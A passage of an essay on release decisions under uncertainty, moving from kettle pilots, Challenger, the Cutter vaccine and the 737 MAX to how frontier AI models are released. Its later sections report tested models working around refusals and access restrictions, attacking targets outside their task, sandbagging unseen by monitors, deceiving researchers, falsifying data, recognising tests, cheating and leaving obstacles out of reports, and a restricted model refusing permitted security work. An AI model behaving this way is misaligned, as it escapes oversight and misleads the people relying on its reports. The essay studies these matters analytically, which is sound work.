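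The calculation assumes that accidents on different trips are independent and equally likely, and that neither the vehicles nor their use will change. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for uses such as self-driving trucks in a mine. It is much less realistic for cars on public roads, whose makers keep changing the software. Summer driving also doesn't represent winter driving, and one test car can't sample every region where the fleet will run.

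Few people would think a self-driving car likely to have no dangerous faults at all, so for early road tests Bishop and colleagues start instead from a belief that accidents are very rare. Suppose a maker is 80% sure that its cars have at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of completing the tests without an accident. Then k is 3, and the maker can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there is no accident, those 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, or a little over four months for the nine cars. The approximation behind these figures holds for only about the first 100 vehicle-months.

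Under this method, one accident reduces confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning sign for a car that should have fewer than one in 100 million. Later it is unreasonable, because a large enough fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents. After a software update, the old record counts in full only if the update made the car no less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that carries the old record over when the assessor can justify believing that the car is no less safe.

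The 95% applies to one horizon at a time. If P is 0.92, there may be an 8% chance of a fault that will eventually cause an accident, and staging doesn't change that. Staging limits how many vehicles are on the road when the accident happens, which helps a lot if the maker can then stop the others. It doesn't help a maker whose whole investment depends on having no accident at all. For that maker, the pilot is like the kettle pilot in which every failure costs 500.

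The first stage also has no operating record, so it depends entirely on the assessment made beforehand. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders of how wrong such assessments can be.

### Slow harms, automatic widening and sunk costs

A bad kettle switch has an 80% chance of failing within 160 boils. The maker could boil one kettle 160 times or 160 kettles once each. These tests are equally informative if the switch fails at random, but the 160 new kettles won't reveal the fault if the contacts corrode over a year. Counting in vehicle-months has the same weakness, because running a hundred vehicles for a month can't show what happens to one vehicle after eight years. For slow harms, the first stage has to last as long as the harm takes to appear, however many people take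 part.

Some harms happen quickly but are hard to see. A program may crash in a way that also stops it from sending a crash report, so the worst-affected users look like people who haven't switched on their computers. The company can catch this by counting the users it still hears from, as well as those who report trouble.

A pilot is also worthless if the maker widens sales whatever happens. If the kettle maker explains away half of the failures and carries on, the expected result falls from 78 to 59. If it explains away all of them, the result is back to 40. Failures are easier to explain away when the advertising is already booked and staff have announced the launch date. The maker can protect itself by writing down what would stop the launch and giving the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on launching.

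Money already spent makes stopping even harder, though it shouldn't affect the decision, since the maker can't recover it either way. The order of spending matters, however. Suppose 200 of the 500 loss is a production line that has no other use, and the maker builds it before the pilot. A failure in the pilot then costs 200 plus 5% of the remaining 300, or 215, and the plan is worth about 63 instead of 78. Making the pilot kettles by hand could cost much less than building the line too early.

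### A release that nobody can recall

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of an open-weight model planned for the following week. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run, copy and change the model. Altman wrote that the company needed more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. Gizmodo (2025) quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, who led the team, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The postponement was the second in about a month, Silicon UK reports.

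OpenAI could offer a model on its own servers to a few customers first and withdraw it if something went wrong. Releasing the gpt-oss weights to 5% of users first would have done little to limit access, because any of them could have shared the files. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that attackers could retrain the published model to remove its safeguards, and that OpenAI could not then add new ones or revoke access. OpenAI therefore had to look for dangers before release.

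It did so partly by acting as an attacker would. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a private copy of the model until it almost never refused an unsafe request, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. The altered model beat OpenAI's existing o3 model on only one of the company's own biology tests, by a single point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

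Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with open-weight models that other companies had already published, and at least one of these scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. They gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little after publication. The comparison is a fair way to measure the loss from publishing the model rather than keeping it private. But if each company adds a little to what the last one published, the total increase could be large, and nobody could reverse it.

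*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI released the model on 5 August. That was 25 days after Altman announced the postponement. The delay met both conditions for a worthwhile wait, since the company could learn from more tests and could still release the model afterwards.

Outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence had to be. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. One of the most urgent recommendations was to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not tell METR what they were, so the reviewers could not check which results would have blocked the model's release.

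## What relying too early and waiting too long have cost

Premature trust and excessive delay have both killed people, but official inquiries have documented the first far more thoroughly than the second.

### Challenger: damage taken as proof of margin

Each of the Space Shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at every joint to hold in the hot gas. On 28 January 1986 a joint on the right booster leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

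The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that the metal parts of the joint would close on the rings under load, but a pressure test in 1977 showed that they bent apart. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the problem was serious and kept the design.

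On the Shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded an O-ring in a booster joint by 0.053 inches. Thiokol later calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted the damage because of that margin of about 5%. A flight in April 1985 came back with 0.171 inches of erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The main ring in that joint had never sealed, and gas had started to erode the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, made the problem a formal constraint on launching, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

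Mulloy blamed the leak test, in which technicians blew air between the rings after assembly. At low pressure, the putty in front of the rings could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure. But the stronger blast made holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The joints at the rocket nozzle had shown damage on 12% of flights when tested at the lowest pressure and on 88% when tested at the highest.

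In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind these decisions. One ring had eroded to only a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Its designers intended the beam not to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor left.

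### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January meant that Challenger's O-rings would be at about 31°F at launch. The coldest on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the telephone conference that followed, in which two Thiokol engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In bench tests, a ring at 100°F had kept contact with the metal, one at 75°F had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

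NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation. They pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the Shuttle until April.

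Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching, but four managers, including Lund, recommended it. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening Thiokol's staff were instead trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't.

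The engineers shouldn't have needed to prove the danger. NASA's acting head put the cost of the disaster at $3.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Challenger Cost*. Suppose a day's delay would have cost $5 million. By the threshold rule, NASA should have waited if the cold added more than 5/3,205, or about 1 in 640, to the chance of losing the Shuttle, even before counting the crew's lives. Boisjoly's evidence was far from proof, but it easily justified suspecting that much added risk. Mulloy's worry about April was reasonable, but NASA could have waited for a warmer afternoon and argued about the temperature rule later.

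The managers also had better evidence than they used. They compared only the flights with damaged rings, which took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. This table uses the Commission's data but leaves out one flight whose boosters sank. "Field joints", the kind that failed on Challenger, connect the booster segments. The last column gives the chance that all four cold flights would be among the damaged ones if temperature made no difference.

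| What is counted | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above | Chance of this by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.4% |
| Field joints, since the stronger leak test | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1.1% |
| Field and nozzle joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 11% |

The link with cold is strong for the field joints, even allowing for the stronger leak test, but weak if nozzle joints are included. Picking the dividing temperature after seeing the data also makes the link look stronger than it is. Still, none of these figures supports a launch 22 degrees colder than anything the rings had experienced.

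### Estimates a thousand times apart

When Feynman asked how likely NASA was to lose a Shuttle on a given flight, working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 earlier flights had all returned, but the managers couldn't claim this as support for their estimate, because such a run had a 79% chance even on the engineers' figure. The record of solid-fuel rockets was better evidence, and it counted against the managers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA set this record aside because those rockets had carried no people. The Shuttle's own record up to and including the accident, 24 successes and then a loss, is nearly 800 times as probable on the engineers'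 figure as on the managers'.

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that NASA put the odds of losing another Shuttle at between 1 in 80 and 1 in 800. The Shuttle retired in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or about one loss in 68 flights.

Feynman found the same slackening of standards in the main engines. Originally, a part could fly for only half the time that two samples had run without failing. After inspectors found cracked turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the earliest crack had appeared. Some then argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

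### Vaughan and her critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan first assumed that NASA's managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how she changed her mind after reading the records. NASA had followed its procedures, the engineers had made repeated repairs, and the Shuttle kept returning safely, so people sincerely came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

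She also warns against judging the story in hindsight. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says that much of what later looked suspicious to outsiders was normal practice in aerospace engineering, where no test could reproduce all the forces of a flight.

Other writers give more weight to pressure. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that night against launching and published a memoir in 2009. The blog post *O-rings and production pressure* (Understanding Society, 2019) draws a somewhat different understanding of the launch from the memoir than from Vaughan's book. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan's argument also has a gap, because evidence that a group had got used to a danger doesn't rule out that it hid the danger or gave in to a customer,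 and getting used to the danger may make both easier.

Her account explains the years of accepted erosion well, but the night before the launch less well. By then Thiokol's engineers did not see the launch as normal, and their managers overruled them within half an hour of hearing that the customer was unhappy.

The dispute matters for prevention because heavier penalties should deter managers who gamble knowingly but do little to stop someone who believes the design is safe. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* questions the use of penalties because people's choices tend to make sense to them in their setting. Under either account, it would help to require the people who want to launch to make the case for it, provided that the rule still applies when the customer complains.

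In 2003, falling foam damaged the wing of another Shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing seven more people. Foam had struck the Shuttle on every mission. Vaughan writes that managers, without adequate data, had classed the damage as something to repair after landing.

### The Cutter vaccine: a line extended past the data

Jonas Salk made his polio vaccine by killing the virus with formaldehyde. When he plotted the amount of live virus on a logarithmic scale, it fell in a straight line until there was too little to detect. He extended the line and kept treating the virus until, according to the line, almost no dose would contain a live particle.

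Tests on the finished vaccine could not confirm this. By the rule of three, a maker who found no live virus in 1,000 doses could be 95% confident only that fewer than 3 doses in 1,000 contained any. That would allow up to 360 contaminated doses in a supply of 120,000. Makers had to rely on the extrapolation for the rest of the assurance, as with Butler and Finelli's program, and it was wrong for some of the vaccine. Clumps and debris could shield virus from the formaldehyde, so the line flattened. The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had seen this flattening in his own experiments.

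A trial in 1954 showed that the polio vaccine worked, and the children who received it came to little harm. But Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis made the vaccine for that trial under rules that required several clean batches in a row. The government dropped this requirement when it licensed the vaccine for general use on 12 April 1955, hours after the trial's results were announced. Cutter Laboratories in California was one of the newly licensed makers.

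Cutter had found live virus in some of its batches, thrown them away and sold the others. It did not have to report the failures, though they were a strong warning that the batches that passed might also contain live virus. If a test catches 80% of contaminated batches and rejects a third of all batches, one in eight of those that pass will be contaminated. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had also seen Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys and had told her superior, but her warning did not reach the committee that advised on the licences.

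*The Cutter Incident, 50 Years Later* (2005), by the paediatrician Paul Offit, reports that about 120,000 doses of Cutter's polio vaccine came from two contaminated pools. They gave 40,000 children a mild form of polio, permanently paralysed 51 and killed five. The infected children passed the virus on to others, paralysing 113 and killing five. In 1958 a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but was still liable, and awarded the plaintiffs $147,300.

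There was good reason to hurry, because polio was paralysing thousands of Americans every year. The vaccine was sound when made properly. After the government tightened the rules on filtering and testing, vaccination resumed, and reported cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. Waiting years would have been a terrible mistake, but keeping the requirement for consecutive clean batches would have delayed only the makers who couldn't meet it.

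### The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether one faulty sensor would leave the aircraft vulnerable.

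Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds, using an existing checklist. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so the pilots in those tests faced a much easier problem than a real crew would. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, Boeing also had a record of one of its test pilots taking more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judging the outcome catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

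On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that was moving the tail, and they landed safely. The airline put the aircraft back into service. The fault recurred the next day with a different crew, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and Boeing started work on new software. In November, pilots from American Airlines' union pressed Boeing to act faster, and a Boeing executive replied that nobody had yet concluded that MCAS alone caused the crash. In December, the FAA estimated that without a software change there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

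The test record alone gives a rough estimate of the risk of another crash before the repair. The forecast t/(t + s), the chance of no further failure, has to be squared because the design had already failed once. The MAX had been in service for 17 months. If its fleet grew steadily, it would fly about 58% as much in the next four and a half months as it had in total until then, so its chance of avoiding another crash in that time was (1/1.58)², or 40%. This estimate is too pessimistic because it ignores how safe airliners usually are. But the safety of other airliners was poor evidence about this design once a single broken sensor had brought one down, and the case for continuing to fly it depended on pilots following the new instructions under stress.

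On 10 March 2019, about four and a half months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the tail motor, as instructed, but were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. Two days later the FAA said its review provided no basis for grounding the aircraft. As at Thiokol, those who wanted to stop had to prove the danger. The FAA grounded the MAX the following day, after many other countries had done so, and kept it grounded in the United States for 20 months. The grounding and its consequences cost Boeing about $20 billion.

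### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND studied the effects of waiting too long in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than human drivers with holding them back until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. Early release saved more lives in nearly every case over the short term and in every case over the long term. In some cases the difference was more than half a million lives over several decades.

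A much simpler model shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 37,000 deaths a year, roughly the American figure at the time, and that self-driving cars take over another 2% of all driving each year once they are on sale. They start 10% safer than people and become 90% safer over 20 years, whether or not they are on sale. Over 40 years, releasing them at once saves about 493,000 lives, while waiting until they are 90% safer saves about 133,000. About three-quarters of the difference arises after the first 20 years, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but early release has put far more of them on the road.

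The result therefore depends more on later improvement than on the first 10%. Kalra and Groves assume that the cars keep improving, partly by learning from the miles they drive. If improvement stopped at 10%, early release would save few lives.

A few shocking crashes might also turn the public against the cars. If this happened after five years in the simple model and led to a ban until year 30, early release would save only about 35,000 lives, far fewer than waiting. But waiting would be the better policy only if the ban were at least 79% likely.

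The hardest objection to approving cars once they are 10% less deadly than human drivers is that a regulator can't tell before release whether a car meets that standard. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that it does takes about 50 billion miles of driving, so the regulator may approve a car that is worse than the average driver. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver who switches to a car that is 10% safer than average may be in more danger than before.

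These objections support staged release with close monitoring more than they support waiting until a design is nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves's model is more convincing as a warning that a strict standard also leads to deaths than as a forecast of how many.

### Streptokinase: the proof that came too late

Streptokinase dissolves the blood clots that cause most heart attacks. From 1959, researchers tested it in dozens of trials, most too small to be conclusive alone. Doctors worried about bleeding, and many wanted clearer proof.

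In *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction* (1992), Lau, Antman and colleagues combined the results of trials of streptokinase for heart attacks in the order the trials appeared. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined results showed a statistically significant fall in deaths. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, which hardly changed the estimate. One of them, an Italian trial of nearly 12,000 patients published in 1986, found that 10.7% of those given streptokinase died within three weeks, compared with 13.0% of those not given it. The FDA approved the drug for intravenous use in heart attacks in November 1987.

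If about half the patients in the later trials went without the drug, and it would have helped them as much as it helped the Italians, the delay led to about 400 avoidable deaths in the trials. Outside the trials, it led to about 2,300 avoidable deaths for every 100,000 suitable patients who went untreated.

The evidence for streptokinase was less clear in 1973 than it is now. Checking for significance after every trial raises the false positive rate, as repeated checks within a single trial do, so the 1973 result was weaker than it looked. The early trials also used different doses and admitted different kinds of patient. A cautious doctor could defend waiting in 1973, but could hardly defend waiting another 14 years. The FDA was not responsible for the whole delay. Streptokinase was already on sale for other uses, so American doctors could have prescribed it, but most wanted the large trials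 first.

### Who sees the harm and who pays for it

The children paralysed by Cutter's vaccine could be identified, and their parents could sue. Nobody can identify the 400 heart patients, because about 13 in 100 untreated patients died in the Italian trial and doctors couldn't tell which of them the drug would have saved. To the families, the disease seemed to have caused these deaths.

Regulators tend to be criticised more for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the agency's approvals of new drugs, but that he could not find one about a failure to approve. An official who approves a bad drug may lose their career, while patients bear the harm when an official is too cautious. Protest can change this, as it did in 1988, when AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters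 to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

Makers have the opposite incentive. They lose sales or a customer's goodwill with every month of delay, while other people bear part of the harm from a bad design. Thiokol's managers risked losing a contract if they opposed the launch, and the astronauts, who would be in the most danger if it went ahead, were not on the call. Such schedule pressure is especially dangerous because it can change a decision without anyone deciding to take a larger risk. A company needs someone who can stop a launch without being punished for it, and a regulator needs someone who takes into account the patients still waiting.

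### Judging the decision apart from the outcome

People judge decisions by how they turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Baron and Hershey described medical decisions to students and gave them the odds the doctor had known at the time. The students rated the same decision higher when the patient lived than when the patient died. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had found that people who know how an event ended think that ending was more predictable than people who don't know it do.

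If the cold had given Challenger a one in ten chance of disaster, the shuttle would probably have landed safely and the managers would have looked sensible, but their decision to launch would have been just as bad. They knew or could have worked out that night that the O-rings had never flown in such cold, that the comparison of past flights left out the undamaged ones, and that waiting would do little harm.

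Studying only disasters also makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose 1% of launches fail, and engineers object before 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes. Investigators who look only at failures will find an ignored warning in four cases out of five, and may conclude that managers should always have known. But a launch that engineers object to has only a 3.9% chance of failing, because most objections come before launches that succeed.

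That is still about 15 times the risk when nobody objects. If a delay does little harm and a failure would be disastrous, the managers should wait, even though the delay will usually prove unnecessary. A 3.9% risk may be worth taking if a delay would cause many deaths, as it does with a vaccine during an epidemic. To estimate such figures, an organisation has to record the launches that went well despite engineers' objections and the products it held back that later proved sound.

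## Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and the companies that build them largely decide for themselves when to release one. They first ask how much harm a model could do, either because someone misuses it or because it does things nobody authorised. This harm is what the kettle maker would call the loss, and it determines how strong the evidence has to be.

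### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks what the company's models can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (helping to develop better AI), and sets a High and a Critical level for each area. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

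A model that reaches one of these levels needs safeguards suited to that level. OpenAI trains it to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs to monitor for misuse, and limits who can use its most dangerous abilities. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also cover development, because the model could do damage before release. OpenAI releases the model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That wording sets no limit on the probability of harm, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI held two models to the same standard.

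Developers also use outside testers and staged access. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published the full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which it placed all three versions of the model at the High level in cybersecurity and biology.

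Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but the February 2026 version dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if an equally dangerous rival carries on. But the change removes the protection when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to accept weak evidence.

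### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model had scored 100% on a test of whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In further expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

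OpenAI responded by restricting what most customers could do with the model. It first gave the advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. On a set of requests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors conversations and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. It accepts that these safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work.

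Restrictions on users do less about a model that oversteps its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on this:

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
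| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI ran the first three tests without the model's usual safeguards. It built the first two after the model was trained, so the model could not have learned from them. Six days after the release, the company added a warning that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

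GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra's is shorter and less revealing. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the launch. The company released the model anyway because its tests showed better behaviour overall.

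### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

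Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task hits an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose that 90 of the 100 obstacles an agent meets in a day are accidents, such as broken links, and ten are limits that somebody set on purpose. An agent that always stops gives up on 90 problems it could properly have solved, while one that always presses on breaks ten rules. Training an agent to be more persistent makes it give up less often but break more rules, much as a looser test accepts more good switches and more bad ones. To reduce both errors, the agent has to get better at telling accidents from deliberate limits, or ask when it is unsure.

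The restrictions OpenAI had used for GPT-6 Astra would not have solved this problem. Vetting customers keeps a dangerous tool away from attackers, but an agent can exceed its authority while working for an honest customer. The downsides of waiting were also fairly small. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so customers lost only the improvement from one version to the next, and OpenAI could still release cheaper models in the same series. It published a system card for one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

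The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects comments from academics, most of whom welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. But all brakes sometimes fail, so a carmaker needs to know how often. Baronchelli also noted that OpenAI's information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford, who wanted independent oversight of such decisions, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope" and "authorisation".

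### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement about GPT-6.1. According to its system card, it performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. But when the new model reports on its work, it is more likely to leave out obstacles it met. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI is still investigating why.

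OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor reporting. In this respect, GPT-6.2 is worse than GPT-6 but may well be better than the rejected model. Without figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the original standard or OpenAI lowered it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money. This timing is a good reason to publish the limits beforehand, though it doesn't show that commercial pressure affected the decision.

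In early tests, GPT-6.2 resisted trickery less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI tightened its safeguards by making it refuse more requests. As a result, it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work, Infobae reports. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for self-improvement, and the company built a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. A version for everyday chat went first to paying subscribers, and GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* says OpenAI had given no date for free users.

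### Models that recognise tests

AI models can recognise tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often reasoned that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this belief made it behave better.

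Apollo's newer measurements are higher. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at its longest reasoning setting. At a slightly lower setting it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. These rates may understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tests that look most artificial may be those for the most serious misbehaviour. The problem would be tolerable if a model recognised only a random half of its tests and behaved well in those, since a run of tests without failures would then lose only half its value, as with a detector that misses half of all failures.

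In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Recognising the test could explain the whole improvement only if GPT-6 Astra did so, and behaved well as a result, in more than 99% of the runs where it would otherwise have cheated. Its written reasoning doesn't suggest a rate that high, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, was more cautious and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence either way.

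The problem is growing, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading with each model, an unchanged score is a sign of decline. He also suspects that the model did badly on purpose in some biology tests, because one outside group found large improvements while others found little or none. Differences between the tests would also explain the disagreement.

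*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects more broadly that counting warning flags on everyday tasks can't support a general claim that a model is better aligned. This is right about rare, high-stakes situations, which everyday tasks don't include. But it undervalues the tests as evidence about everyday use, where most customers will encounter the model and where a model that works around fewer restrictions is an improvement in itself.

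### A score that depends on how testers count cheating

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours if it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

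Running more of the same tests would not close this gap, because it comes from how success is defined. Someone who wants to use the model for honest work can reasonably count cheating as failure. But a cheating run may still show considerable ability, so someone assessing how dangerous the model could be has reason to give the run some credit. The two ways of scoring give results that differ by a factor of about 25, and a release decision that depends on which one is right needs a better test.

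### Behaviour that appears only at scale

A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to millions of people. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts will usually be absent from the tests but appear daily after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict such behaviour. The method estimates the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it does. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, and the method extends that pattern to much larger numbers of prompts.

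Here is an invented example of the type of curve they fit, in which each tenfold increase in rarity takes the square root of the probability:

| Share of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
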